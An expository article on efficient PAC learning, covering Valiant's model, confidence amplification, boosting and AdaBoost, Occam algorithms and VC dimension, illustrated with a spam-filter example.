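# Efficient PAC learning: which classes can be learned in polynomial time, and which provably cannot

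## What PAC learning requires

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning from examples, introduced by Leslie Valiant in 1984. It belongs to computational learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science. In this model, an algorithm receives random examples, each labelled yes or no, and must produce a rule for labelling new ones. The rule may be slightly wrong, and the algorithm may occasionally fail altogether. The field's main question is which kinds of rule an algorithm can learn in this way with a reasonable number of examples and amount of computation.

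### From a spam filter to a definition

*Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, introduces the subject with spam filtering. A user has marked some old emails as spam and the rest as wanted, and a program must sort the mail that arrives tomorrow. A program that memorizes the old spam and blocks exact copies makes no mistakes on the old mail but is nearly useless on new mail. Suppose it describes each email by 50 yes/no features, such as whether the text contains the word "prize" and whether the sender appears in the address book. There are 2^50 possible descriptions, about 10^15, so if new mail is spread evenly over them, one million memorized emails will match fewer than one new email in a billion. To do better, the program has to generalize, which requires a prior assumption about what a spam rule can look like.

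In PAC learning, an email reduced to its features is called an instance. Instances are usually strings of n bits or lists of n real numbers, and X is the set of all of them. A concept is a function that labels each instance 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and the target f is the concept that gives the true labels. f is unknown, but it belongs to a known set of concepts, the concept class C. For example, C might be the set of all conjunctions, which are rules like "contains 'prize' AND the sender is not in the address book". A conjunction can include each feature, include its negation or leave it out, so there are 3^n conjunctions over n features.

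Instances come from a probability distribution D over X, which in the example describes how often each kind of email turns up. The learner knows nothing about D. Each labelled example is a pair (x, f(x)), with x a fresh draw from D, independent of all the others. Having seen its examples, the learner outputs a hypothesis h, whose error is

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], for x drawn from D.

This is the chance that h mislabels one new instance from the same source. Mistakes on emails that never arrive cost nothing.

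Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, defines a PAC learner roughly as follows. An algorithm A is a PAC learner for C if there is a function m(n, ε, δ) such that, for every target f in C, every distribution D over X, and all ε and δ between 0 and 1, A uses at most m(n, ε, δ) examples and has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a hypothesis h with error(h) ≤ ε. The error parameter ε is the "approximately" in the name, and the confidence parameter δ is the "probably". The value of m is the sample complexity. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a successful filter mislabels at most 5% of future mail, and if many users each train a filter on their own random mail, at most about one in a hundred should get a filter that does worse.

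Much of the difficulty comes from the order of the quantifiers. The definition fixes the algorithm A and the sample size first, and A must then succeed for every target f and every distribution D. If the target came first, every class would satisfy the definition, since for any single f there is an algorithm that ignores the data and outputs f. Fixing the distribution before the sample size also weakens the definition, though less obviously. On a countably infinite set of instances, any fixed D puts nearly all its probability on finitely many of them, so a program that memorizes every label will succeed once its sample is large enough to contain those. But the required sample size depends on D, and no single size works for all distributions, so this program is not a PAC learner.

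Neither ε nor δ can be zero. For ε, suppose two rules in C agree on every email except one kind, which arrives with probability one in a million. A learner with 1,000 examples will miss that kind about 999 times in 1,000, and must then guess which rule is the target, because both fit its data. A larger sample helps under this D, but that kind of email can be rarer still under another distribution, so no finite sample size guarantees ε = 0 with any useful confidence. For δ, suppose D gives probability one half to each of two instances, and two rules in C agree on one instance and differ on the other. A sample of 20 contains only the instance on which they agree with probability 2^−20, about one in a million, and the learner may then output a rule that is wrong half the time.

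### Efficiency, and two ways to fall short

The requirements so far do not limit computing time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of its input. For an input of size n = 100, n² is 10,000 while 2^n is about 10^30. As a working rule, theorists treat polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth as infeasible. The rule is crude, since an algorithm that takes n^50 steps is also impractical, but it does not depend on which computer runs the algorithm.

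Efficient PAC learning is PAC learning in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target. Reading an example takes at least one step, so the time bound also bounds the number of examples.

The size of the target is on that list because many classes contain both short rules and enormous ones. A DNF formula is an OR of terms, each an AND of variables or negated variables. Every yes/no function on n bits has a DNF formula, because the formula can have a separate term for each instance that gets a yes. If we ignore size, the class of all DNF formulas is therefore the class of all functions. So we count the terms, s, and ask whether a learner can find the formula in time polynomial in both n and s, which allows more time for longer formulas.

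The definition must also limit the time needed to evaluate the hypothesis. Otherwise, a learner could finish almost immediately by outputting a program that stores the sample and does all the work only when asked for a label. Servedio therefore counts a learner as running in time t only if it outputs its hypothesis within time t and the hypothesis can be evaluated on any instance within time t.

A learner can fail because it has too few examples. If C contains every function on n bits, the labels seen so far do not constrain the label of an unseen instance, so the learner has to see a large share of all 2^n instances. For yes/no rules, a single number, the VC dimension, governs how many examples are needed to learn a class. A learner can also fail because it has enough examples but too little time to use them.

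The second kind of failure is easiest to see with a consistent-hypothesis finder, an algorithm that takes any sample labelled by a target in C and outputs an allowed rule agreeing with every example. By a standard bound that Servedio reproduces, a finder that picks its rules from a finite set H is a PAC learner as soon as the sample size reaches

m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Let H be the set of all spam filters that fit in 1,000 bits of code. There are at most 2^1000 of these, and with ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives a sample size of about 70,000 emails. But trying the filters one by one until one fits all 70,000 could take 2^1000 attempts, or about 10^301. The same problem arises for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which covers practically everything a computer can evaluate quickly on n bits. A polynomial number of examples is enough to determine such a circuit approximately,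 so the difficulty is entirely in finding it. Most of the theory of efficient learning concerns which classes allow a faster method than exhaustive search.

### What the learner may output, and what it competes with

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules it may output, which need not be the same as C. A proper learner outputs only rules from C. An improper learner may output any rule that is quick to evaluate. For example, it could return a weighted score with a cut-off when the target is a conjunction. That is fine for a user who only wants the mail sorted, but it might not suit someone who wants to read and check the rule. The distinction matters even more for negative results, because an improper learner has more ways to succeed. A proof that no efficient improper learner exists is therefore stronger than a proof about proper learners, and usually takes stronger assumptions.

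The definition above also assumes that some rule in C labels everything correctly, which is called the realizable setting. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls this assumption very strong but standard in computational learning theory. Real inboxes violate it because a genuine invoice and a fake one can share all 50 features, and then no function of the features labels both correctly.

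In the agnostic setting, which David Haussler formalized in 1992, that promise goes away. D becomes a distribution over pairs (x, y) of instance and label, the error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y, and the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output an h with

error(h) ≤ (smallest error of any rule in C) + ε.

If the best conjunction mislabels 8% of the mail and ε is 0.02, an error of 10% counts as success. A learner can therefore meet the agnostic requirement and still filter spam poorly if C contains no accurate classifier.

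In both settings the obvious strategy is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the allowed rule with the smallest average loss on the sample. For yes/no labels the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so in the realizable setting ERM over C means finding a consistent rule. ERM can fail for some classes. Over the class of all functions, for example, it can choose the memorizing program, which minimizes the sample loss. ERM works when the sample is representative, meaning that every rule's average loss on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error. The rule ERM picks then has true error at most ε/2 above its sample error. That sample error is no larger than the sample error of the best rule in C, which is at most ε/2 above the best rule's true error. The true error of ERM's rule is therefore within ε of the best rule's. The law of large numbers gives this closeness for any one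 rule fixed beforehand, but ERM chooses its rule after looking at the data, so the closeness has to hold for all the rules at once. Sterkenburg explains this stronger property, called uniform convergence, as the link between ERM and learnability.

### P, NP, RP and reductions

When the number of examples needed is not the obstacle, researchers usually argue that a class has no efficient learner by starting from another problem they already believe is hard. The terms used in these arguments come from complexity theory.

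P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a DNF formula with at most s terms fits a given set of examples is in NP, because the formula is the proof and an algorithm can check it by evaluating it on each example. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

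A problem is in RP (randomized polynomial time) if some randomized polynomial-time algorithm never answers yes when the correct answer is no, and answers yes at least half the time when the correct answer is yes. Twenty independent runs reduce the chance of missing a yes to less than one in a million. RP contains P and is contained in NP. It matters in learning theory because a proper PAC learner, when given examples drawn at random from a finite list, gives a randomized algorithm for finding a rule that fits the list. Hardness proofs for proper learning therefore usually assume that RP and NP differ.

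A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any question of type A into questions of type B whose answers settle the original question. A fast algorithm for B then yields one for A, so if A is hard, B must be hard too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

### Where the model came from

Mathematical theories of learning existed before 1984. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied learners that read an endless stream of examples and must eventually settle permanently on a correct rule, with no limit on how long this takes. His theory of inductive inference grew out of computability theory, which studies what algorithms can compute, regardless of speed. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in statistics, determined when frequencies in a sample approach the true probabilities for a whole class of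 events at once, whatever the distribution. Their result gives sample sizes but not a method for computing the rule.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, combined a polynomial limit on computing time and a probabilistic standard of success in one definition, then exhibited whole classes of rules that meet it. He considered the inductive inference literature closest to his own work in rigor, but it dealt with grammars and recursive functions, not Boolean functions. Servedio judges that the definition was new in giving computation and statistics equally central roles. Blumer and three co-authors (1989) used Vapnik and Chervonenkis's statistical results to extend Valiant's model to regions of n-dimensional space. Sterkenburg traces the name "pac-learning" to a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird.

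Valiant's 1984 model differs slightly from the one in today's textbooks. His learner could call two routines. EXAMPLES returned only random positive examples, so a spam learner would have received spam from it but no wanted emails. ORACLE classified emails that the learner made up itself. An example could leave some features undetermined, in which case it counted as positive only if the concept was true for every way of filling them in. Valiant allowed this because a learner might have an enormous number of features available, and he wanted the time needed to learn to depend only on those that natural examples mention.

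In Valiant's model, the output program could never accept a negative example, but it could reject positive examples with total probability up to 1/h, where h was an adjustable parameter. The chance that learning failed was also limited to 1/h, so h controlled what ε and δ now control separately. Valiant remarked that two parameters would be more precise, and that other classes might require allowing errors on both positive and negative examples. The output also had to come from the same class as the target, so his learners were what is now called proper. Some of his results came close to the modern form. For example, his algorithm for k-CNF formulas (ANDs of clauses, each an OR of at most k variables or negated variables) never calls ORACLE.

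### What the guarantee takes for granted

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no reasoning can justify inferring future cases from past ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reports his argument that a demonstrative proof gives the wrong kind of conclusion and an argument from probability would be circular. A PAC guarantee is a theorem about unseen cases, so it looks like a reply to Hume, and philosophers have taken it up as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Formal Learning Theory* credits Gilbert Harman with bringing the idea to them, in lectures and then in a 2007 book with Sanjeev Kulkarni.

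The theorem, however, holds only under certain conditions, and these raise Hume's question again. One condition is that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Servedio defends this as natural, since an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah may get no use from the lesson in a rain forest. But spammers reword their messages once filters begin to catch them, and the filter's guarantee then no longer holds. Strevens, discussing Harman and Kulkarni's book, points out that assuming such a regularity already assumes some uniformity in nature, and that a version of Hume's problem remains even so. Valiant accepted the restriction and concluded that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless, because a learnable concept is only "a short program that distinguishes some natural inputs from some others".

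The other condition is that the target lies in a class the learner knows beforehand. Agnostic learning drops this condition, but its guarantee still depends on the class, because it only compares the learner with the best rule in the class. Sterkenburg concludes that these guarantees justify a method only relative to a chosen class. He does not count this as a defect, and thinks the useful question is how to proceed rationally from assumptions one already holds. Zhao (2018) is less satisfied, and argues in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction* that no algorithm can decide in general whether Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem applies in the way one needs. This rules out only a universal test, since for a particular class such as conjunctions, counting the rules is enough to establish a finite sample bound.

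The condition about the class is easier to check than the one about the source of the mail. A user can set aside some labelled mail and test the finished filter on it. If the class was badly chosen, the filter will make many mistakes. But no amount of old mail can show whether next month's mail will come from the same source.

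## What the error and confidence parameters cost

A PAC learner must work for every value of the error parameter ε and the confidence parameter δ, and smaller values take more data and time. Running the learner several times and keeping the best result reduces δ. It does not reduce ε, because if the learner's spam filters always mislabel 40% of the mail, the best of them does too. Reducing ε means giving the learner examples from altered distributions and combining the rules it outputs.

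### Raising confidence by repetition

Suppose a learner outputs an accurate spam filter with probability 1/2, and otherwise its filter may be useless. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1988), in *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability*, showed how to turn such a learner into one that succeeds with any probability below 1. Their method runs the learner k times, each time on fresh examples, then counts each filter's mistakes on a new set of labelled emails and outputs the filter with the fewest.

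The runs are independent, so all k fail with probability at most 2^−k. For 11 runs this is 1/2,048, which is under 0.0005.

The test adds a second way to fail, because a bad filter can have a low error rate on a small test set. In the version Servedio describes, each run has a target error of ε/2, and the test estimates every filter's error to within ε/4. A successful run's filter has an estimate of at most 3ε/4. The winning filter's estimate is no higher, and its true error is at most ε/4 above its estimate, so its true error is at most ε.

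A test that needs fewer emails works in the realizable setting, where a successful run can get close to zero error. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) contains a version of it. Each run aims for error ε/4, and the learner outputs any filter whose error on the test set is below ε/2. A filter with true error at most ε/4 fails this test only if it makes at least twice as many mistakes as expected. A filter with true error above ε passes only if it makes fewer than half as many as expected. With v test emails, standard tail bounds put the probability of either outcome at no more than exp(−vε/12) per filter. For ε = 0.05 and 11 filters, 2,400 test emails keep the total probability of a wrong result below 0.0005.

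The whole procedure therefore fails with probability at most 0.001. If each run uses 1,000 examples, it takes 13,400 examples in all. To lower the failure probability a thousandfold, to one in a million, we need 21 runs and about 4,200 test emails, or 25,200 examples, which is less than twice as many. In general, the number of runs is about log₂(2/δ) and the test set has order (1/ε)·log(runs/δ) examples, so the total number of examples grows only with log(1/δ).

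The starting success rate can be lower than 1/2. A learner that succeeds with probability 1/100 needs about 760 runs to bring the chance that every run fails below 0.0005. A bound on average error is also enough, because if a learner's error averages at most ε/16, then by Markov's inequality it exceeds ε/4 in at most a quarter of runs.

Defining efficiency as time polynomial in 1/δ is therefore equivalent to the seemingly stricter definition, time polynomial in log(1/δ). A learner that meets the first definition can be converted into one that meets the second for the same class by fixing its δ at 1/2, which makes its dependence on δ a constant, then running it repeatedly and testing the hypotheses it outputs.

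### When the test is expensive or unreliable

In the agnostic setting, even the best rule may make many mistakes, which makes the test noisier. On 400 test emails, the measured error has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points for a filter with true error 1%, and 2.3 points for one with true error 30%. Telling apart two filters whose errors are near 30% and differ by ε takes order 1/ε² test examples, rather than 1/ε. *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (2025) states that amplification in this setting needs order (1/ε²)·ln(1/δ) test examples, in addition to about ln(1/δ) runs, so the dependence on δ is still logarithmic.

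The argument also depends on the test emails being independent of the filters. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied an adversary who reads the entire sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. Such an adversary can match the corruptions in the training examples to those in the test set, so the usual proof no longer applies. They found a more delicate method that still achieves amplification, with an overhead of log(1/δ) times a polynomial in 1/ε′, where ε′ is the extra error the user will tolerate.

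### From weak learning to strong learning

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked how little accuracy a learner can have and still be useful. They defined a weak learner as a polynomial-time algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a rule with error at most 1/2 − γ, for every target in the class and every distribution. The advantage γ may shrink as instances and targets grow, but it must stay at least one over a polynomial in their sizes. Coin tosses have error 1/2, so a weak learner only has to do slightly better than chance. A strong learner meets the full PAC definition.

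Running a weak learner many times and taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily strengthen it. This would work if the runs made independent mistakes, but the definition allows a weak learner to output the same rule every time, in which case the vote is wrong on the same 40% of emails as that rule.

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, found a way around this and proved that every weakly learnable class is strongly learnable. His construction calls the learner three times:

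1. It runs the learner on the original distribution and gets a rule h₁.
2. It filters the incoming examples so that h₁ is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. On this mixture h₁ is no better than a coin, so the learner must find something new. The result is h₂.
3. It keeps only examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, and runs the learner on those to get h₃.

The final rule is the majority vote of the three. If each has error at most a on its own distribution, Schapire showed that the vote has error at most 3a² − 2a³ on the original one. This equals the error of a majority vote of three rules that make independent mistakes, each with probability a. For a = 0.4 the bound is 0.352, a small gain. But the combined procedure is itself a learner that works on every distribution, so it can replace the weak learner in the same construction. Repeating this lowers the bound from 0.352 to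 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and then 0.028, which takes five levels of the construction and up to 243 weak rules.

Filtering can be slow when h₁ is almost always right, because the learner may draw many examples before h₁ misclassifies one. Schapire's algorithm therefore estimates the error of h₁ first and stops if h₁ is already good enough.

The theorem also strengthens negative results, because if no efficient algorithm learns a class to 99.9% accuracy, then none reaches even 51% on every distribution.

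### AdaBoost

Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, replaced the nested votes with a single vote and proved that his algorithm combines the smallest possible number of rules. But it requires γ as an input, which nobody knows in practice. Freund and Schapire's later algorithm, AdaBoost, doesn't need γ because it measures each rule's error as it runs.

AdaBoost works on a fixed sample of m examples, with labels +1 and −1. It gives each example a weight, initially 1/m, and repeats four steps for T rounds:

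1. Call the weak learner on the weighted sample to get a rule h_t.
2. Add up the weights of the examples that h_t gets wrong. Call the total e_t.
3. Give h_t the voting weight α_t = ½ ln((1 − e_t)/e_t), which is larger for more accurate rules.
4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by exp(α_t) and of each correct one by exp(−α_t), then rescale so that the weights again sum to 1.

The final rule outputs the sign of α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x). If e_t = 0.4, step 4 multiplies the weights of the misclassified examples by 1.22 and the other weights by 0.82. After rescaling, the misclassified examples hold exactly half the total weight, so h_t has error 1/2 on the new weights. Schapire's second step uses the same idea.

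To see how quickly the vote fits the sample, let Z_t be the number that step 4 divides by when it rescales. Multiplying out all the updates shows that the average over the sample of exp(−y·f(x)) equals Z₁Z₂…Z_T, where f is the weighted sum of votes and y is the true label. Whenever the vote is wrong, y·f(x) is zero or negative, so that example contributes at least 1 to the sum. The fraction of the sample that the vote gets wrong is therefore at most the product of the Z_t. Each Z_t equals 2√(e_t(1 − e_t)), which is at most exp(−2γ²) when e_t ≤ 1/2 − γ. Hence

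training error ≤ exp(−2γ²T).

If each weak hypothesis has error 0.4, then γ is 0.1 and the bound on training error after T rounds is exp(−0.02T). With 1,000 examples, the training error is a multiple of 1/1,000, so it must be zero once the bound falls below 1/1,000. This takes 346 rounds, since ln(1,000)/0.02 is about 345.4.

All 346 calls to the weak learner have to succeed. For a total failure probability of 0.01, each call may fail with probability at most 0.01/346, about one in 35,000. Repetition can again achieve this, and a weak learner that succeeds half the time needs at most 16 attempts per call. AdaBoost can detect the failures without any test data because it can compute e_t exactly on its own sample.

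### Why fitting the sample is enough

A program that memorizes the sample also makes no training mistakes, so the training bound alone doesn't guarantee accuracy on new mail. The vote differs from memorization because its number of voters grows only with the logarithm of m. Suppose the weak learner picks from a million possible rules and the votes have equal weight, which gives the same training bound if γ is known. There are at most (10⁶)^T such votes. With a million examples, T is 691, and the bound for consistent rules from a finite set limits the error to just under 1% at δ = 0.01. With only 1,000 examples, that bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

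Margins give a better analysis than this counting argument, under which extra rounds should do harm because they add voters. The margin of an example is the share of the voting weight on the correct label minus the share on the wrong one. After ln(m)/γ² rounds, every training example has a margin above γ/2. For γ = 0.1, the correct label gets more than 52.5% of the vote. A vote with clear margins is nearly equivalent to a much smaller one, because a constant multiple of 1/γ² voters, chosen from it at random, would give the same answer on most examples.

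Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, used margins to show that AdaBoost's true error is at most of order

(d/(γ²m))·ln(γ²m/d) + ln(1/δ)/m,

where d is the VC dimension of the weak rules, a measure of their variety that the next section explains. T does not appear, so running longer does not weaken the guarantee. Høgsgaard credits ChatGPT 5.5 with a significant part in the proof. Earlier work had found weak learners for which AdaBoost does this badly, so the bound is the best possible for AdaBoost in general, up to a constant.

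Running AdaBoost on several random resamplings of the data and taking a majority vote of the results can remove the logarithm in the first term. da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) analyse this version in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*. It needs order d/(εγ²) + log(1/δ)/ε examples, which is optimal for some classes of weak rules. Boosting therefore turns any weak learner into one whose running time and sample size are polynomial in 1/ε. The advantage γ has a larger effect than ε, since halving it multiplies both the number of rounds and the first term of the sample size by four.

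### Where boosting fails

Boosting needs a learner that works on every distribution, because it keeps changing the distribution. If the learner is guaranteed to work on only one distribution, weak learning no longer implies strong learning. Kearns and Valiant showed this for monotone functions under the uniform distribution. A function of n bits is monotone if switching an input from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0. Some constant rule or single variable always beats guessing by a small amount, so weak learning is easy. To see why strong learning fails, suppose n = 100 and consider functions that equal 1 on instances with more than 50 ones and 0 on instances with fewer. Such a function is monotone however the instances with exactly 50 ones are labelled. There are about 10^29 of these instances, or 8% of the total. A learner that has seen only a tiny fraction of them must guess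 the rest, so its error will be about 4%, however long it runs. A booster would shift the weight onto those instances, where the weak learner's guarantee does not apply.

Some classes avoid this problem. In *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes*, Prairie and Tan (2026) keep the distribution fixed and change the target. They join k random instances into one long instance and label it with the XOR of the k labels, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the class is closed under this operation, the weak learner can learn the new target slightly better than chance. A decoding algorithm for error-correcting codes then turns the weak learner's output into a short list of rules, at least one of which is close to the original target. Testing the rules on fresh examples identifies a close one. Under the uniform distribution, the method calls the weak learner only once. Monotone functions are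 not closed under XOR, so the two results are compatible.

The same idea reduces the number of calls in the ordinary setting. General-purpose boosters need order log(1/ε)/γ² calls. Freund proved that no such booster can do better on every class, but his proof uses a class with a single random function for each n. For classes closed under XOR, Prairie and Tan's method needs only order log(1/ε) calls, each on somewhat longer instances.

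Boosting also has trouble with wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels in an inbox are wrong and the weak learner finds the best possible filter. AdaBoost's next update puts half the weight on the mislabeled 5%, which the filter appears to misclassify, and on the new weights the filter is no better than a coin flip. Agnostic boosting therefore makes a different assumption about the weak learner. The correlation of a rule is 1 − 2·error, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect rule scores 1. An agnostic weak learner must reach a correlation of at least γ₀ times the best in the class, minus a slack ε₀. With γ₀ = 0.2 and ε₀ = 0.05, if the best filter has error 10%, the weak learner must reach a correlation of 0.11, which means an error of at most 44.5%. If the best filter has error 45%, the required correlation is negative, so guessing is enough.

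*Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) gave an algorithm that works whenever γ₀ exceeds ε₀, but it calls the weak learner exponentially many times. In *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026) reduced the running time to a polynomial in the sample size when the other parameters are fixed. The exponent grows quickly as γ₀ − ε₀ shrinks, so the algorithm is unlikely to be practical for very weak learners. Faster methods exist, but they need more examples. Up to logarithmic factors, any agnostic booster needs on the order of d/(γ₀²ε²) examples in the worst case, so the bound grows as 1/ε² rather than the 1/ε of the realizable case.

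The threshold of 1/2 in the definition of weak learning counts all mistakes equally. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) separates false positives from false negatives. In a spam filter, these are good mail blocked and spam let through. If a learner always keeps false positives below p and false negatives below q, as fractions of all mail, boosting works exactly when √p + √q < 1. A learner with p = 0.001 and q = 0.6 meets this condition, although it may be wrong on 60% of the mail. Boosting fails when the condition doesn't hold, because coin tosses with a suitable bias can then meet the same guarantee.

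A learner may instead guarantee one of several such pairs, depending on the distribution. If the pairs that count as success are unknown, the booster cannot test whether a run succeeded. Bressan and colleagues show that repetition still works if each run succeeds with probability above 2/3. Their method combines the outputs using a centerpoint, a version of the median for points in more than one dimension.

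### The examples no learner can do without

Learning any nontrivial class requires at least on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/δ) examples, whatever the method. A class is trivial if it contains only one rule, or only two rules that disagree on every instance, in which case one example identifies the correct rule. Any other class contains two rules that agree on some instance a and disagree on some instance b.

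Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, use these two instances to put a number on the argument that ruled out ε = 0. They give b a probability just above ε and a the rest, so a sample of m examples misses b with probability about (1 − ε)^m, and the learner must then guess its label. To keep this probability below δ, the learner needs at least

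m = ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ)

examples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, that is about 131. A learner that tosses a coin to label b is still wrong half the time, so randomness changes the bound only slightly.

Repetition multiplies the learner's entire sample size by log(1/δ), so it does not quite match this lower bound. In the resampled version of AdaBoost, the confidence parameter only adds a term of order log(1/δ)/ε, which matches the bound up to a constant.

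## How many examples are enough for yes/no rules

Every learner needs on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/δ) examples, even for a class of three rules, and richer classes need more. If the class is finite, a sample size calculated from the number of rules is always enough.

### Counting the rules

Consider a learner that picks its output from a finite set H and always agrees with its whole sample. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. The learner can fail only if some bad rule agrees with all m examples, and four steps bound the probability of that:

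1. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it labels all m correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
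4. This is at most δ when εm ≥ ln|H| + ln(1/δ), which gives

m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The bound holds for any distribution D and any consistent rule the learner picks. For AND-rules over 100 variables, |H| is 3^100 and ln|H| is 109.9. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the sample size is (109.9 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 2,290 examples, although there are 2^100 possible instances. Lowering δ to one in a million adds only 184 examples.

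The same bound shows that polynomially many examples are enough to learn polynomial-size circuits if we ignore computing time, as Servedio points out. To specify a circuit with 1,000 two-input gates on 100 variables, we choose one of 16 operations for each gate and two sources from among the 1,100 variables and gates. There are therefore at most (16·1,100²)^1,000 such circuits, so about 336,000 examples are enough at the same ε and δ.

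### Short rules predict well

In 1987, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth turned this count into a theorem about short descriptions, which they named after Occam's razor. At most 2^k rules have a k-bit description, so a consistent rule from that set has error at most (k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. The labels in the sample take up m bits, so to guarantee error of at most 5%, the rule's description must be at most about 7% as long as the list of labels.

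The description may grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. Let size(c) be the length in bits of the shortest description of the target c, and fix constants α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1. An Occam algorithm takes m examples labelled by c and outputs a consistent rule h with

size(h) ≤ (n·size(c))^α · m^β.

Substituting this length for k and solving for m shows that the algorithm is a PAC learner once m is of order

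(1/ε)·log(1/δ) + ((n·size(c))^α/ε)^(1/(1−β)).

The condition β < 1 excludes memorization, since a program that stores the sample needs at least m bits. It is also a weak condition, because the theorem still gives a polynomial sample size at β = 0.99, though the exponent is 100.

David Haussler's method for learning AND-rules with few relevant variables needs fewer examples because it outputs a short rule. Suppose there are 10,000 variables and the target uses only five literals (variables or negated variables). The learner considers only literals that are true on every positive example, and repeatedly adds the one that rejects the most remaining negative examples. The target's five literals together reject every negative example, so at each step some literal rejects at least a fifth of those left. After 5·ln(m) steps, where m is the number of examples, none remain. With about 9,200 examples,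 the output has at most 46 literals, and there are few enough rules of that length for this many examples to suffice for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. A bound based on all 3^10,000 AND-rules would require about 220,000 examples.

Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990 for classes that are closed under exception lists. In such a class, a polynomial-time algorithm can take any rule and a finite list of exceptions and output another rule in the class that differs from the first exactly on that list. Boolean formulas, circuits, decision trees and finite automata all have this property. If such a class is efficiently PAC learnable, it also has an Occam algorithm. This algorithm runs the PAC learner on random draws from the sample, with error parameter ε′, and then patches the roughly ε′m examples that the learner's output gets wrong. A smaller ε′ leaves fewer exceptions but allows a longer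 rule. If the rule's length grows as 1/ε′, then setting ε′ = 1/√m makes both the rule and the exception list grow as √m, so β is about 1/2.

AND-rules are not closed under exception lists, because changing the label of one instance usually gives a function that is no longer an AND. But if the learner may output a vote among several rules, boosting gives a converse for every efficiently learnable class. The vote fits m examples using a number of rules proportional to log m, and the length of each rule does not depend on m.

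### Shattering and VC dimension

There are infinitely many halfspaces, so ln|H| is infinite and the counting bound gives no finite sample size. On any finite sample, though, a class can produce only finitely many labellings. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

A class shatters a set of instances if every possible yes/no labelling of the set comes from some rule in the class. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. If d is finite, the class shatters at least one set of size d, but not necessarily all of them, and no set of size d + 1.

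For example, rules that label one interval of the real line yes and everything else no have VC dimension 2. They shatter any two points, since an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. No set of three points can be shattered, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

Halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. It is at least this large because halfspaces can label the origin and the n points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 in every possible way. A threshold of −1/2 labels the origin yes, and +1/2 labels it no. With either threshold, a weight of +1 on a coordinate labels the corresponding point yes, and −1 labels it no. The VC dimension is no larger because, by Radon's theorem, any n + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. No halfspace can label one group yes and the other no, since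 it would have to give the shared point both labels. For example, four points in the plane either include one that lies in the triangle formed by the others or are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross.

The VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters in these examples, but not in general. The rules "sin(ax) > 0" on the real line have one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension. A finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|, because shattering d instances requires 2^d different rules.

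### From infinitely many rules to finitely many labellings

The Sauer–Shelah lemma says that a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

labellings of m instances, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. For m ≥ d this is at most (em/d)^d, a polynomial in m. Halfspaces in the plane, with d = 3, produce at most 1,351 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings of 20 points.

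The proof is by induction, with one instance x set aside. Each labelling of the other m − 1 instances extends to x in one or two ways, so the number of labellings of all m instances is the number for those m − 1 plus the number that extend in both ways. The labellings that extend in both ways cannot shatter a set of d instances, because adding x would give a shattered set of size d + 1. They therefore have VC dimension at most d − 1, and adding the two counts gives the recurrence of Pascal's triangle.

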